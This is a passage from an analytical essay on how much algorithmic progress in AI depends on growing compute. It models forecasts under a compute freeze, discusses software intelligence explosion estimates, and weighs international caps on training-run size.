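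When applied to history, the two specifications swap conclusions about whether compute limits algorithmic progress. In the first, freezing experiment compute lowers research effort below its actual level, although extra researchers could make up the difference. In the second, research effort depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, which stays the same if both are frozen, so the same researchers would have improved algorithms as fast as they actually did. Compute looks like a severe bottleneck in the second specification only because frontier training compute keeps growing, so each relevant experiment needs more compute.

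Neither version of the model can answer this question, because $Q$ is a single number that doesn't depend on scale. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that some gains appear only in large experiments.

Better algorithms could also let researchers do more with a fixed compute budget, since reaching a given loss would take less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic improvements have made past experiments more efficient. But they make the final training run more efficient too. An experiment at the full size of that run still takes as much compute as before, so researchers gain only if smaller experiments are informative.

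Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that estimates of how much progress research effort produces rely on data from years when compute was growing rapidly. Such estimates may credit researchers with gains that were possible only with more compute.

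Growth in compute doesn't fully explain the progress either, because research staff also grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a shortage of labor rather than compute, in which some research tasks still require people and the rest run on computers. With half the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited compute raises research capacity to only four times the human labor available.

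Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to improve on such unreliable data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute each research team gets, perhaps using AI systems in place of some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

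### Small machines and scarce compute

The Transformer is the strongest evidence that discovery didn't depend on enormous compute budgets. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. By Barnett's figures, that machine could have completed all the published experiments in under six days at full speed. Byte-pair encoding took about a quarter as much compute. AdamW and RMSNorm came from university researchers.

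The Transformer's published experiments were small by the standards of the 2020s, but they took over 700 times as much compute as the Johns Hopkins language model of 2010. They also built on earlier research whose compute Barnett doesn't count. The history supports the claim that researchers could have found the Transformer without the compute available in the 2020s, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have found it with the compute available in 2010.

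A shortage of compute would also have changed what researchers worked on. Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what such effort can find, because its contestants focus on one small model. They invented some new methods, but most of their speedup came from published research, which might not have existed if compute had been frozen.

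DeepSeek, the usual example of a company that became inventive because it was short of chips, was short of compute only in comparison with its American rivals. In Barnett's catalogue, the experiments behind its mixture-of-experts design and its memory-saving form of attention took about 3,000 and 4,000 times as much compute, respectively, as those behind the Transformer.

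## What does this imply for forecasts in which compute stops growing?

Forecasts of AI progress usually multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year and effective compute about 14-fold. Over $t$ years, effective compute grows by a factor of

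$$g^{\,t} \times 2^{12t/T}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth factor of training compute and $T$ is the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency in months. A freeze sets $g$ to 1, so everything depends on $T$.

### Five years without more compute

The evidence so far suggests three values for $T$: 8 months from the records of past models, 13 months from the reconstruction at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, and 18 months from Patel and Han's small training runs, in which efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. The table applies each value to a five-year freeze in compute. The last column uses scaling exponents of 0.093 and 0.18.

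| Doubling time | Gain in effective compute | Years of growth at the old 14-fold rate | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 181-fold | 2.0 | 38 to 61% |
| 13 months | 25-fold | 1.2 | 26 to 44% |
| 18 months | 10-fold | 0.9 | 19 to 34% |

If compute kept growing, five years at the old rate would multiply effective compute by about 570,000. Even the row with the largest gain is lower by a factor of more than 3,000. The 18-month rate comes from test scores, so its conversion into loss is especially rough.

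A common mistake is to set compute growth to zero and keep the 8-month rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the usual estimate of algorithmic progress with the Solow residual, which is the part of economic growth that economists can't explain by growth in labor and capital. Researchers likewise credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, that residual includes a contribution from the growth in compute:

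$$\text{measured growth} = p + qc$$

Here $p$ is the yearly growth in efficiency at fixed compute, $c$ is the yearly growth in compute, and $q$ is how strongly the gain rises with compute, all in logarithms. If compute stops growing, progress loses $qc$ as well as the direct contribution of compute growth.

The curves for the LSTM and the Transformer give an extreme case, in which $p$ is zero. Gundlach and colleagues calculate growth of 63% a year from these curves. A forecaster who extended that rate through a five-year freeze in compute would predict an 11-fold gain, but the curves imply no gain. Using the 8-month rate where the 13-month rate applies is a milder version of the same mistake, and overstates the gain over five years about sevenfold.

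The 13-month rate may be too fast, because it includes the switch to the Transformer. At the slower rate without that switch, the gain over a five-year freeze would be only twofold, or about fivefold with the more generous allowances for mixture-of-experts models and better data. A 25-fold gain rather than a 5-fold one could therefore depend on researchers finding one more change as important as the Transformer.

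### Two ways to read the past

The simplest forecast is that progress at constant compute will stay about as slow as it has been. It could be slower, because some past gains came from discoveries that researchers can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

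But scale-dependence also makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress. Tillman explains that if most improvements are scale-dependent, each increase in compute makes new ideas available that were useless or invisible at smaller scales. Larger experiments wouldn't change which ideas were available if every improvement were scale-independent.

The reconstruction that Tillman uses shows how much the level at which compute stops growing could matter. Its 21,400-fold gain compares 2025 algorithms with an LSTM, both at 2025 compute. If developers had already had that much compute in 2017 and had made the same discoveries on the same dates, the gain would also have been 21,400-fold, compared with 155-fold at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP.

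Algorithmic progress could therefore be fast while compute is frozen, but only if researchers make new discoveries that are worth as much at today's scale as the Transformer was. The Transformer's own growing advantage can't produce that rate of progress again.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, similarly points out that scale-dependent algorithms can raise capability much more at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. The paper leaves the question of whether they do to future work, partly because the data contain too few suitable models.

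Tillman offers general reasons to expect more room for improvement at larger scales. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't, and good organization probably helps a group of 10,000 people more than a group of 10. These analogies make it plausible that a larger system has more ways to improve, but we can't infer from them how many improvements remain undiscovered at $10^{27}$ FLOP.

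If new pools of ideas do open with scale, the pace of algorithmic progress could also change after compute stops growing. Tillman expects researchers to explore each pool more thoroughly as more of them get enough compute to work on it. The largest-scale methods would be the least explored when growth stopped, so progress might be relatively fast in the first years. It would probably slow later, since no new pools would open.

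### A slowdown in research as well as training

The constant doubling times in the table assume that research continues at its past pace. A freeze on total compute would also stop the growth in experiment compute, which that research partly depends on.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the strongest version of this view. They assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research:

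$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is experiment compute. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas become harder to find, and $\lambda$ sets the returns to more experiments. When $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress too.

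This model forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its own spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays those that complete them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown begins.

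The dates depend on time horizons doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations of more recent trends, under which AI systems would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If time horizons grew faster before the slowdown, the delays would also be shorter, because systems would reach more of the milestones before it began.

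Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown rather than a freeze, but their equation can be solved for constant $E$. If efficiency is growing at rate $r_0$ when compute stops growing, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = \left(1+\beta r_0 t\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Starting from an 8-month doubling time, the gain after five years is about 6-fold if $\beta$ is 1 and 13-fold if $\beta$ is 0.5, compared with 181-fold if the old rate continues. These gains are close to the ones for the slower doubling times, but this model assumes that every improvement works equally well at all scales. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find while the number of experiments stays the same. If improvements also depend on scale, the freeze would slow progress in both ways.

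Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, halving the growth in compute reduces the growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The relationship is linear, so stopping compute growth would reduce it by about 90%, provided the companies kept hiring at the same rate.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests. But both families consist of ordinary dense Transformers, so the comparison couldn't have detected a change in slope like the one between the LSTM and the Transformer. There were also signs of diminishing returns at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed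 for those, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

### Automated research on fixed hardware

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves their successors, and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing without any more hardware. Compute would stay fixed while the research workforce grew enormously. Whitfill and colleagues rule out such an explosion by assumption, because extra researchers have no effect in their main model.

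Most analyses focus on the returns to research, $r$, which measure how much software efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8, times as efficient. Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software also means more research on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. During steady growth, researchers can estimate $r$ as

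$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, identifies two problems with such estimates. The first is that they assume software efficiency triples each year, whereas his best guess is that it grows tenfold. Using his figure would raise $r$ and make an explosion more likely. He expects the estimates to rise several-fold, but the formula uses the logarithm of annual growth, so replacing 3 with 10 only about doubles $r$. The second problem is that the estimates count gains from scaling up training compute as results of research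 effort. Removing those gains would lower $r$.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that if algorithmic progress is half as fast at constant training compute, $r$ is also half as large, which could very plausibly block an explosion. Halving the range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, entirely below the threshold. Doubling the range first, to allow for Ho's faster rate of progress, roughly cancels the halving. But Ho's tenfold rate covers data and post-training, while the evidence for halving concerns pretraining loss, so nobody knows whether the halving applies to both.

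A calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how much depends on this choice. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With software efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates the actual effect at about 9%, based on Anthropic staff's reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which is described in the paper as very likely an overestimate.

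Changing only the growth of software efficiency moves the threshold past that 9%:

| Assumed growth of software efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as in the paper | 15% |
| Half that growth rate, for scale-dependence | 31% |
| Tenfold a year, Ho's best guess | 7% |
| Half of Ho's growth rate | 15% |

Only the first row comes from the paper. The other rows keep its assumption that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as the same gain in compute. According to the paper, this assumption may fail if progress depends on scale. The table therefore can't determine whether an explosion is near, but it shows that the uncertainty about software progress is large enough to change the answer.

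Ho suggests that automated researchers might get around the limit on training compute by finding improvements that work equally well at every scale, or ones that look unimpressive in small runs but save a lot of compute at the frozen scale. He thinks both kinds would be hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already, but he doesn't rule out that a very large number of capable automated researchers could succeed.

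Better data is another possible route. AI systems could build better training environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results, and this might not require larger training runs. Forethought warns that past improvements in data mostly brought it closer to the best that human experts can produce. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes computation and is probably harder. Forethought expects such problems to slow an explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

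Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, though still possible. He gives about a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. That 100,000-fold gain would be far beyond anything in the five-year table, so even a small probability of it has a large effect on the average forecast. A forecast for a compute freeze should therefore treat automated research as a separate scenario instead of blending it into one doubling time.

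### Caps on training runs

Governments could also limit the size of individual training runs without freezing total compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would also restrict research on better algorithms. As Tillman quotes it, the proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so that a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models.

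The rate of algorithmic progress determines how quickly such a cap loses its effect. Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the cap. The table shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match a run of Grok 4's size that uses today's algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress | Years until the cap allows the equivalent of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (Ho's guess, with data and post-training) | 2.7 |
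| Threefold a year (the proposal's assumption) | 5.7 |
| Doubling every 13 months | 9.7 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 13.5 |

Tillman argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, a cap would last longer than the proposal assumes, and there would be a weaker case for restricting research, which the proposal concedes is controversial and normally a bad idea. Enforcement would also be easier. The proposal estimates that 16 H100 processors can complete a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. A run that small would match today's runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP after about four years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or after about seven if it doubled every 13 months.

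However, a cap on compute per run would still let laboratories do more runs. Experiment compute could keep growing, so research might not slow as it would under a freeze on total compute. Scale-dependence would limit researchers mainly because they could not benefit from methods that only help above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

The more serious objection is that a cap is meant to limit capabilities, not pretraining loss. Capabilities also improve through data, distillation and post-training, which may depend less on the size of the pretraining run. Epoch AI's newsletter compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the comparison implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. That figure isn't a clean measure of algorithmic progress, because it rests on one test and includes any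 help the newer model got from larger ones, though such help is also a way around a cap.

Distillation could weaken a compute cap suddenly rather than steadily where larger models already exist. By mid-2025, according to the proposed agreement, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and openly released many of them. A smaller model could learn from their outputs without exceeding the cap. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself allow a developer to surpass the largest models available.

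Post-training could raise capabilities further. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length improves them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost much more to run. The proposed agreement would limit post-training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP, presumably too little for the largest modifications. Tillman suspects that reasoning training also depends on scale, because it reinforces successful attempts, which small models rarely produce. That would strengthen a low cap more than one at $10^{24}$ FLOP, since DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on a base model that took only three times that much compute.

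The opposite policy is to let compute grow but restrict research to slow algorithmic progress. Tillman discusses one such proposal, *AI 2040*, which would increase the largest training runs from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{32}$ in 2035. He expects the proposal to achieve less than its supporters hope, because with enough compute, even a poor implementation of a scale-dependent improvement is easy to notice.

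Suppose a new method saved a factor of 3 at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its advantage grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does in the fitted curves. It would save a factor of roughly 140 to 570 at $10^{32}$ FLOP. Researchers wouldn't need much skill or careful tuning to detect such a difference.

A government that controlled the largest clusters could stop anyone from testing new architectures on them, and an improvement could then remain undiscovered however large it was. But each increase in compute would raise the reward for breaking the rules and make a smaller, unauthorized experiment more likely to succeed. Restrictions that worked at $10^{26}$ FLOP might therefore need to be much stricter by $10^{32}$.
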